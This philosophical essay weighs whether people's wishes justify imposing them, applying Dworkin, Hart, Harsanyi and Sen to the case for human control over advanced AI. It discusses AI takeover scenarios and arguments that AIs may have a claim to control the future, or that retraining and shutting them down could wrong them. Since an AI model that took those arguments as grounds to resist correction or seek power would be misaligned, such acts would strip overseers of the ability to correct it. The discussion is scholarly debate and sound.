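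A person's past wishes can also stop giving them much reason to act. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted most to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He then lost the desire, though he never came to think that poetry mattered less. Most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. If a wish he held for seventeen years gives him so little reason to act, it is unclear why it should oblige anyone else to act.

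### Counting other people's preferences

A government can choose between policies by satisfying as many preferences as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones. In a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that this is fair only if officials leave out certain preferences. He was discussing the University of Texas law school, which refused to admit a black applicant, Heman Sweatt, in 1945. Most Texans at the time probably preferred segregation, so a simple count of preferences might have supported it.

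Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are about a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. A white applicant who wants segregation because it would reduce competition for places has a personal preference. If he also wants black people kept out because he despises them, that preference is external.

His main example is a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose the town has 100 residents, who all feel equally strongly:

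| Residents | Number | Personal preference | External preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmers | 40 | Pool | None |
| Theatre-goers | 45 | Theatre | None |
| People who use neither but admire athletes | 15 | None | Pool |

The theatre wins by 45 to 40 if the town counts only personal preferences, but the pool wins by 55 to 45 if the town counts all preferences. Dworkin calls counting them all a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from their own preference and from the preference of someone who likes to see them swim. The theatre-goers lose because their neighbours think less of them. In a harsher example, healthy racists want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than a black patient who needs it more. If officials count the racists' preference, the sicker patient may lose the medicine because of other people's contempt.

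In practice, officials often cannot separate the two kinds of preference. A white student's wish for white classmates is about his own company, but he may have it only because he looks down on black people. Dworkin concludes that where prejudice is widespread, no argument from people's preferences can fairly justify disadvantaging its victims.

One reader objected that support for welfare programmes and charity also depends on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books that he had nothing against holding such preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without them. An official may argue that a welfare programme is fair, but its fairness does not depend on whether most people favour it. On this view, a person who wants the world to be more equal should argue for equality, and officials should judge that argument without counting the person's wish as a further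 reason.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, attacked this argument in a 1979 essay that Nino (1992) reprints in *Rights*. He denied that anyone's preference counts twice in the pool example. The swimmer and the admiring neighbour each count once, and ignoring the neighbour would be undercounting. Hart thought that the disinterested support of liberal heterosexuals may well have been decisive when England legalised homosexual relationships in 1967, and it is hard to see whom that support treated unfairly.

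Hart also denied that losing to other people's external preferences is always an insult. The majority may simply be telling the losers, "You and your supporters are too few." If a vote takes away someone's freedom of worship, the wrong lies in losing that freedom, and it would be just as wrong if the majority had acted from self-interest. Hart added that if rights existed only to block prejudiced majorities, people would have fewer rights as their society became more tolerant, and none against a tyrant who ignores majorities.

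Hart is right about the arithmetic, and his account of why people need rights is more convincing than Dworkin's. But his objection does little to support someone who wants to impose a wish on others. At most, it entitles them to have the wish counted once in a fair vote, and some liberties should be protected whatever the result.

### Leaving out ill will

Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought social policy should maximise a sum of everyone's utilities. This makes malicious preferences a serious problem. If 1,000 spectators each gain 0.1 from watching a beating and the victim loses 60, the spectators' combined gain of 100 exceeds the victim's loss, and the beating appears justified.

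In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences from the sum, including those from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians count everyone's preferences out of goodwill towards everyone, so they have no reason to help one person satisfy ill will towards another. Excluding the spectators' pleasure leaves only the victim's loss of 60. Harsanyi later said that the sum should exclude all external preferences.

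One can accept this exclusion and still think that the sadist benefits from getting what he wants. In Parfit's example, someone most wants a life of secretly hurting people. The Success Theory implies that such a life would be best for him, which Parfit doubts we can accept. But even someone who accepts it can agree with Harsanyi that nobody has a reason to provide him with victims.

Deciding which preferences are antisocial is difficult. A freed slave may want the former owner to lose the fortune that slaves earned for him. This could be resentment, which Harsanyi would exclude, or a desire for justice, and the preference may look the same either way. To classify it, we need to know whether the owner deserves to keep the money. Harsanyi hoped to base morality on people's preferences, but he needs this moral judgement before he can add them up.

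Excluding all external preferences avoids that judgement but also excludes many wishes for others' good. Suppose a town is deciding whether to drain a marsh, and some residents want to keep it for the sake of the herons. If the town ignores their wish, it can take the herons into account only by giving weight to the herons' own interests, which is probably what the residents wanted.

### Two readers and one book

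The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that acting on wishes about other people's lives can conflict with a very small amount of personal liberty, even when everyone affected agrees.

Sen imagines a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two men whom he later called Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather Prude had to read it.

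| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose society wants to rank the three outcomes while letting each man decide whether he reads the book, and while respecting any preference both men share.

1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. He prefers that nobody reads it, so society ranks "nobody" above "Prude".
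2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. He would rather read it, so society ranks "Lewd" above "nobody".
3. Both men prefer that Prude reads it rather than Lewd, so society ranks "Prude" above "Lewd".

Society now prefers Lewd to nobody, nobody to Prude, and Prude to Lewd. This is a cycle like the three directors', although each man's own ranking is complete and transitive. Whichever outcome society picks, it either overrules one man about his own reading or rejects an outcome that both men prefer. Sen proved that if a method of choosing always respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one choice each, it will face this conflict for some set of individual rankings.

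The trouble arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, both would be content for Lewd to have the book. Excluding only malicious preferences would not achieve this, because Prude may sincerely want to protect Lewd. Officials would also have to set aside that well-meant wish, as Dworkin recommends.

One objection is that the two men could make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd promises not to. Both would prefer this to Lewd reading it, and free people can agree to limit their own choices. Sen answered that enforcing the deal would mean checking that Prude was really reading and not just turning the pages, which would itself be a serious intrusion. Even if the deal worked, Prude would owe it to Lewd to read the book only because he had agreed to, not because Lewd wanted him to.

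Nozick argued instead, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, that rights should not help determine a social ranking. People first exercise their rights, which settles some facts about the world, and society then chooses among the possibilities that remain. Once Prude has declined the book and Lewd has picked it up, society has nothing left to rank. This removes the cycle, but as Sen pointed out, both men would have preferred another outcome.

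### Holding a wish and imposing it

Prude's preferences are coherent and may come from concern for Lewd, but they do not entitle him to take the book from Lewd. If wanting the world to be a certain way gave an agent the right to make it so, Lewd would have the same right to make Prude read. Each would then have authority over the other's reading but not his own. Giving the right to whoever has the stronger wish would not help, because fanatics would then control everyone else.

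People are sometimes entitled to act on a wish about someone else's life, but the wish may not be what entitles them. A passer-by who wants an assault to stop is justified in pulling the attacker away because the victim has a claim not to be hurt. That claim would equally justify a passer-by who had no particular wish to get involved. If the justification would be just as good without the wish, the wish did not give the person the right to act. The same test works for property, promises and fair votes. It applies to any agent, including both sides in the dispute over whether people or AI systems have a better claim to decide the future.

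A wish can matter a great deal to the person who has it, and she can often pursue it without imposing it on anyone. Suppose a retired ranger wants the forest to survive the timber sale. She can write to the newspapers, raise money to buy the land, or spend the rest of her life campaigning. In the last case, the Success Theory implies that her life will have gone better if the trees survive. According to Hart, her wish should count once if the matter comes to a vote. Dworkin holds that the forest service should listen to her reasons but disregard how strongly she wants the forest to survive.

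## Human preferences about the future as a reason for human control

The retired ranger wants one forest to survive. Many people have a larger wish, that humans should go on having a say in what happens to the world, even after their own deaths. The second main argument for human control of advanced AI starts from that wish:

1. People want humans to keep a say in how the future goes.
2. Such a wish can give people a reason to act, even if they cannot prove that humans are worthier than AIs.
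3. If people lose control to AI systems more capable than they are, they may never get it back.
4. So people may keep control of AI.

This argument applies even if AI is not hostile. It would apply to an AI that managed every forest on Earth very well but refused to return any of them to human control.

The first premise is a claim about public opinion, and this report has little direct evidence for it. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson reports that most people who answered his informal question worried far more about AIs with different values than about future humans with different values, and presumed that those humans would still share much more of what they care about. His respondents follow a futurist online and are not a representative sample of the public, and people can fear AI without wanting a say in the future. The premise is still plausible.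 If Nozick was right that people would refuse a machine that produced their results for them, a good future delivered entirely by AI would leave many of them dissatisfied.

The second premise is weaker than it may look, because having a reason to campaign or vote does not give anyone a right to overrule others. The conclusion requires some further ground, such as a right people already have.

The conclusion can also refer to either temporary or permanent human control. Under temporary control, people keep the ability to correct and replace AI systems while they find out what those systems want, and may later share power or give it up. Under permanent control, humans rule forever, or one generation fixes the values that will guide everything afterwards. The third premise supports temporary control much better, because nobody could undo a permanent arrangement either.

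### Putting humans first, and welcoming strange minds

*It's OK to be biased towards humans* gives the version of the argument that rests on partiality towards humans. It begins with a dispute over companies training image generators on artists' pictures. The companies' defenders said that the programs learn much as people do, so they may learn from the same pictures. The artists answered that the programs don't really learn. The essay rejects an assumption both sides shared, that anything sufficiently human-like must be treated as a human. It argues that justifications have to stop somewhere, and that a society may stop at human welfare. It adds that intelligence would be a poor substitute, since a book of wonderful theorems would be worthless in a universe with nobody to read it.

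An obvious objection to putting humans first is that racists also put their own group first. The essay answers that racism is bad because it diminishes the dignity of other humans. This assumes the point in dispute, that the distinction between humans and non-humans matters more than distinctions among humans. But the essay is less partial to humans than its title suggests. It would also extend concern to animals and to peaceful, artistic aliens, because of "people-y qualities" that are hard to define. It also accepts that future humans might trust an AI enough to give it their future, so it does not defend permanent human control.

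Partiality has limits in ordinary life too. A father may feed his own children first, but he may not take food from the children next door. A bias towards humans can similarly explain why people spend their own effort and resources on a human future, but it does less to justify what they do to others for its sake.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a cosmopolitan version of this argument in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the companion site to their book. They respond to people such as the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, given that humans succeeded earlier species. Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind, including those with values nothing like their own, and they want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They oppose building it with present methods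 because they expect such a superintelligence to kill everyone and then create almost nothing of value.

Soares illustrates this with a parable. An AI burns the Earth for fuel, tears apart the stars of young alien civilisations, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The shows are extremely complex, because no two puppets say the same thing. But nobody is watching, because the AI has no feelings and has destroyed everyone who had them.

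Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can welcome unfamiliar values and still consistently reject most of the values an AI might have, because most possible minds would not welcome other values in return. A mind that takes every resource in its region of the universe leaves none for any other civilisation, human or alien. They call this "a cosmic paradox of tolerance".

The cosmopolitan version combines a wish for a universe full of flourishing minds with a forecast that AIs built by present methods would not bring one about. If the forecast is right, even someone with no special loyalty to humans has a reason to keep humans in control. That reason disappears if the forecast is wrong, but the partial version does not depend on the forecast. The cosmopolitan ideal is also something that some humans happen to want, and an AI could understand it perfectly without sharing it.

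### Human descendants will change too

Hanson thinks people blame AI for changes that would happen anyway. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that human cultures are very changeable, that they have changed over the past 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. People might then live to see far more powerful descendants with alien values. Hanson hopes these descendants would let older minds retire and live off their investments, but he says this is far from assured.

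Hanson also regards AIs as descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), published in Quillette, he argues that it is a mistake to treat them like invading aliens and fight them because they are strange. His *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) attributes hostility toward AIs partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hanson argues that their reasoning would apply to humans too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that knowing how a mind was trained reveals little about what it will want once it is powerful, and that minds with anything valuable in them are rare. Hanson replies that culture and natural selection shape humans much as training shapes other minds, so the same reasoning would predict that our own descendants will be joyless and kill anyone weaker. He thinks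 that joy is probably common, that training reveals something about later wants, and that people may have a long time to reward good behaviour and respond to bad.

A commenter replied that random changes to a blueprint will ruin an engine, but an engineer can make changes that keep it running. People who love joy can likewise deliberately raise others who love it. This answers Hanson only to the extent that people do steer their descendants' values, and he doubts that they steer them much.

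Joe Carlsmith's essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" is about how people should treat agents whose values differ from theirs. In one of the essays, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, he examines Hanson's critique and argues that Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that AIs will have to fit into a human economy to claiming that they will have roughly human values. Hanson also relies on laws and social pressure to restrain AIs, and these may not protect humans once AIs have most of the physical power.

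Carlsmith takes the point about human descendants more seriously. Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. We are, but Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost anyone is glad that their own values came to exist. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after thinking it through. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, he would have betrayed his own deeper values by making it permanent.

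Hanson, however, does not think that reasoning drives most changes in values. If he is right, and our descendants' values would horrify us even after full reflection, we have reason to worry about our descendants as well as AI. A comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* similarly points out that earlier humans would not endorse these changes, so the changes are themselves a problem and no reason to accept an AI takeover.

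Still, the comparison with descendants counts against permanent human control based on people's present wishes. Anyone who wanted to stop human values from drifting would have to keep their own grandchildren's values from changing too, and no generation has ever had that kind of control over the future. Nobody decided, for example, that farming should replace hunting and gathering. Hanson adds that if people had understood what changes were coming, they would probably have voted against most of them, including many that turned out well.

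Temporary control is different, because people can keep the ability to switch off AI systems while their own cultures go on changing. Children who reject their parents' religion rarely kill their parents, whereas everyone dies in the feared AI takeover. One of Hanson's readers also noted that he had passed over this large difference.

### Whether preferring human values is arbitrary

Barnett's argument depends less than Hanson's on AIs resembling humans, though he expects them to think much as we do in many respects. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial moral perspective. He strongly disagrees with the values of many humans but still respects their autonomy and legal rights. He would bring AIs with different values into the legal system and let them have some control over the future, as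 people do with their children.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* applies this to utilitarianism. If what matters is how many preferences are satisfied, it makes no difference whether they belong to humans or AIs, and AIs will satisfy their own preferences whether or not developers align them with human preferences. Barnett grants that the argument would be much weaker if alignment made future beings more likely to be conscious.

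Barnett also rejects the comparison between an AI takeover and an asteroid strike. A large enough asteroid would end civilisation, whereas AIs that displaced humans could continue it and might spread it across the galaxy. He thinks such a takeover is more like one generation replacing another. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they still sound impartial.

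A defender of the partial version can accept all of this but deny that people have to be impartial. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the impartial standard and reply that the AI civilisation would be worth very little. Barnett answers that nobody has good evidence about this either way, so we should suspend judgement.

But suspending judgement does not make all the options equal when one of them is irreversible. Suppose that, on an impartial scale, a future under human control is worth 6, and a future under AI control is equally likely to be worth 12 or nothing. Suppose also that people could find out which by waiting, at a cost of 1:

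| Policy | If an AI future is worth 12 | If an AI future is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Keep control for ever | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keep control, find out, then decide | 11 | 5 | 8 |

Human and AI futures have the same average value here, so the numbers are not biased towards humans. Waiting is still the best policy, and would be as long as it lost less than 3 in value. This result depends on people being able to learn what an AI future would be like and being willing to act on what they learn. If they would refuse to hand over control regardless of what they learned, waiting would be worth only 5, less than either of the other policies.

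Barnett's objection is therefore stronger against permanent human control than against temporary control. An impartial person could not justify permanently ruling out AI successors regardless of how good they turned out to be.

Barnett separately objects that waiting would harm people alive today. AI could speed up medicine, so if it is delayed, some people will die of diseases that it would have cured. He thinks faster development is the better choice for someone who puts the risk of human extinction from AI below about 15%. This is a serious objection to delay, but people could use AI to look for cures while keeping the ability to stop it. The objection applies to control only to the extent that keeping this ability requires slowing down.

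The comparison with generations also leaves out how the older generation dies. Parents usually die after a full life, and their children do not kill them to take their property. Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, which gives them a reason to prevent it regardless of their species' worth.

### If AIs have wishes too

If wanting a say in the future gives humans a reason to keep control, it gives an AI that wants a say the same kind of reason to take control. Many theories of desire allow that an AI could want a say. Wishes alone therefore cannot determine who should decide, just as Prude's and Lewd's wishes did not determine who should read the book.

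Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* offers a way to break the tie. Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about Clippy often treat two complaints as one. The first is that it would kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The second is that it would use the universe for something they consider pointless.

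To separate these, he imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their own money filling their garages with stacks of paperclip boxes. In a liberal society their hobby is their own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music. He then supposes that they are also cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and that through honest trade and open persuasion they gradually become more powerful than all other groups combined. Everyone else will always be safe and have plenty, but most of the resources of the distant future will become paperclips.

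Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste. But he does not think it resembles an invasion, since distant galaxies do not belong to us, and it is more like losing a race to settle empty land. He distinguishes between defending one's own boundaries, competing with someone who wants different things, and attacking them to get what one wants. Some uses of force can be justified in defence but not in competition.

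This supplies part of what the second premise lacked. People may stop an AI that is about to kill them because they have a right not to be killed, whatever they wish for the distant future. Their wish for a future full of joy instead of paperclips gives them a reason to compete for influence by fair means, but it does not by itself entitle them to use force against a peaceful AI.

The second part of the objection is that control itself may wrong AIs. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith contrasts creating a person who loves joy with breaking into the house of someone who loves paperclips and rewiring her brain while she sleeps. Training changes an existing network again and again, and at some point the network may have come to want things, including not to be changed. Retraining it would then be closer to brainwashing, even though AI developers sometimes describe training only as creation.

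Carlsmith allows that retraining an AI may sometimes be justified. He imagines a Nazi who is about to shoot five children and can be stopped only with a dart containing a drug that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks it is permissible to fire the dart because the Nazi is about to commit murder, but it would not be permissible to fire it at a peaceful neighbour for stacking paperclips. Similarly, people may be justified in changing an AI's values to stop it from killing them if they have no safer or more peaceful option. They would need a different justification for turning it into an ideal servant once everyone was safe. The people defending themselves would also have created the danger, which complicates the appeal to self-defence.

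How much weight AIs' wishes should have depends partly on which AIs matter morally. Carlsmith is unusually open to respecting agents that are not conscious, partly because he doubts that morality can rest so heavily on current ideas about consciousness. One commenter on *It's OK to be biased towards humans* argued that the problem need not arise, because a well-aligned AI would turn down rights if offered them. The essay's author replied that some people think it is unethical to create such subservient beings.

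The same commenter pointed out a problem with counting every AI equally. Someone could simulate a trillion beings, edited to suffer terribly unless a certain policy passed. If each had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could create a majority. So even people who accept that AIs' wishes matter need some limit on who may create new voters, and how many.

Unlike Hanson's and Barnett's main points, the worry about wronging AIs applies as much to temporary control as to permanent control, because people would exercise temporary control through retraining and shutdown too. People cannot yet check an AI's values, but this justifies using those methods only as far as safety requires.

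### One generation ruling all the others

C. S. Lewis raised a different objection in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). As Carlsmith recounts it in his essay on the book, Lewis imagined science advancing until one generation could decide what its descendants would value. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but they would be weaker, because their ancestors would have already decided how those machines would be used. Even within the ruling generation, only a very few people, whom Lewis called the "conditioners", would hold this power. He thought the conquest of nature would end with a few hundred people ruling billions.

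Lewis accepted that parents and teachers have always shaped the young. But he thought they used to pass on a morality that they believed bound them too, like old birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners would believe in no such morality, and would be more like poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

Carlsmith thinks that people who succeeded in aligning a superintelligent AI could end up in much the same position. A worldwide vote would not entirely remove the problem, because the voters would still belong to one generation, or a few, and might be vastly outnumbered by the people who would live with the result.

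Carlsmith denies, however, that shaping future values has to be tyranny. Suppose that someone can create either Alice, who loves paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and that whoever is created will receive a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. The creator chooses Bob, knowing that he will make joy. Carlsmith argues that Bob is not a slave, since nobody threatens him or locks him up, and he makes joy because he loves it. His brain, body and options could be exactly the same if he had come into existence by chance, so he is just as free as he would have been then. He is also glad to exist, and the creator hasn't overridden Alice's wishes, because she never existed.

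If we declined to choose how the future goes, chance, natural selection and other people would shape it instead, and Carlsmith sees no reason to think that these are always better. Natural selection, for example, also produced parasitic wasps and smallpox.

These replies show that influence differs from tyranny, but not that all influence is acceptable. Carlsmith himself gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Every copy is as free as Bob and glad to exist, yet the dictator still seems to have taken something he had no right to.

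Lewis's objection is therefore strong against any plan to settle the future's values now, but much weaker against temporary control. If people keep the ability to correct AI systems and pass it on, their children can use it differently. Without it, their children will have no say and may live under values that an AI fixed.

### Which humans

The first premise is that people want humans to have a say. If a few executives or officials controlled the most capable AI, most people might have no more say than if the AI controlled itself.

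People who warn about AI are often frustrated by the question "aligned with whom?", because it doesn't matter who was supposed to control an AI if nobody can. Carlsmith compares their frustration to that of watching people fight over a poisoned banana. But he thinks the question exposes a problem in one common argument for keeping AIs from power. According to that argument, human values are fragile, so an agent that pursued even slightly different values to the extreme would destroy nearly everything worth having.

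Humans also have slightly different values. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday choices, such as giving to charity. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life. If small differences in values are always fatal, people cannot trust anyone else, or even their future selves, whose values may have changed.

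Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than a paperclip-maximizing AI would. Some people expect humans to agree after enough reflection, which he calls a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Anyone who would deny AIs control over the future because values are fragile therefore has to explain why the differences between humans' values are small enough to be safe.

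In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Soares accepts that a small group may have to take drastic action to prevent a catastrophe, because the world has no competent institution to do it. He insists that the group must then hand back the question of how the future goes, not decide it themselves. He is fairly optimistic that they would, since anyone able to align a superintelligent AI would probably also see why they should give up the power. The serious alignment researchers he knows are already trying to work out how to do that.

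This is weak reassurance because Soares is describing his own colleagues, and the people who end up in charge of a powerful AI may instead be company owners or state leaders. Even people who sincerely intend to give up power could later decide that the danger had not quite passed. Control by a few is therefore an urgent objection to temporary control, which may not stay temporary. Control by a few would also undo the case for waiting in the table above, which assumed that people would act on what they learned.

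### Steering without settling everything

Soares advises against locking in the moral opinions of the present, or of any company, government or nation. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morality two thousand years ago. He recommends leaving the question of how to shape the universe to some healthy process that allows for moral growth. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say it would be dystopian to tie the future forever to the values of 21st-century humans.

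One commenter objected that no such process is neutral, because there are many ways to let values develop, they lead to different outcomes, and whoever picks one does so by their own standards. Another replied that people are likely to agree on the most important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong. They need not agree on matters of taste, such as ice cream, because the universe is big enough for everyone to live as they like. This reply is less convincing if people disagree about whether animals or digital minds can suffer, since one person's private life could then include what another regards as torture. So the present generation will have some influence on which values develop, but it can try to ensure that later people are able to undo that influence.

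Carlsmith tries to combine steering with tolerance. He wants people to give some weight to what other agents want, simply because they want it, without adopting their goals. People would leave other agents alone within their own sphere, help them when that takes little effort, and use force mainly against things like murder, slavery and torture.

Carlsmith would extend this to AIs. Yudkowsky once proposed that an extremely advanced and trustworthy AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He included all of humanity, not just the AI's programmers, for reasons such as fairness and "not being a jerk". Carlsmith points out that if people already shared the world with AIs that mattered morally, the same reasons would seem to support including those AIs. He also sees a practical benefit. There may be a period when neither humans nor AIs can be sure of winning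 a conflict, and AIs that expect a fair share of the future would have more reason to cooperate.

But tolerance is not enough by itself. A society could respect property, hold fair votes and still end up with no love, joy or even consciousness. Carlsmith concludes that agents who care about such things need enough power to preserve them, so he does not want people simply to give up power. He also does not claim to know exactly where the boundaries lie. It is unclear, for instance, who owns an empty galaxy, or whether a government may tax rich paperclip makers to help poor staple makers. He thinks humanity should become much wiser, and find a fair and legitimate way of deciding, before it makes any irreversible choice.

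For the forestry service, this would mean keeping humans in control for now. The rangers could still hear the AI's objections to the timber sale, let it manage one grove as it prefers, and set a date to review how much more to trust it with. They would not write a charter that binds their successors, or the AI's, to a plan for what the forest must look like in two hundred years.
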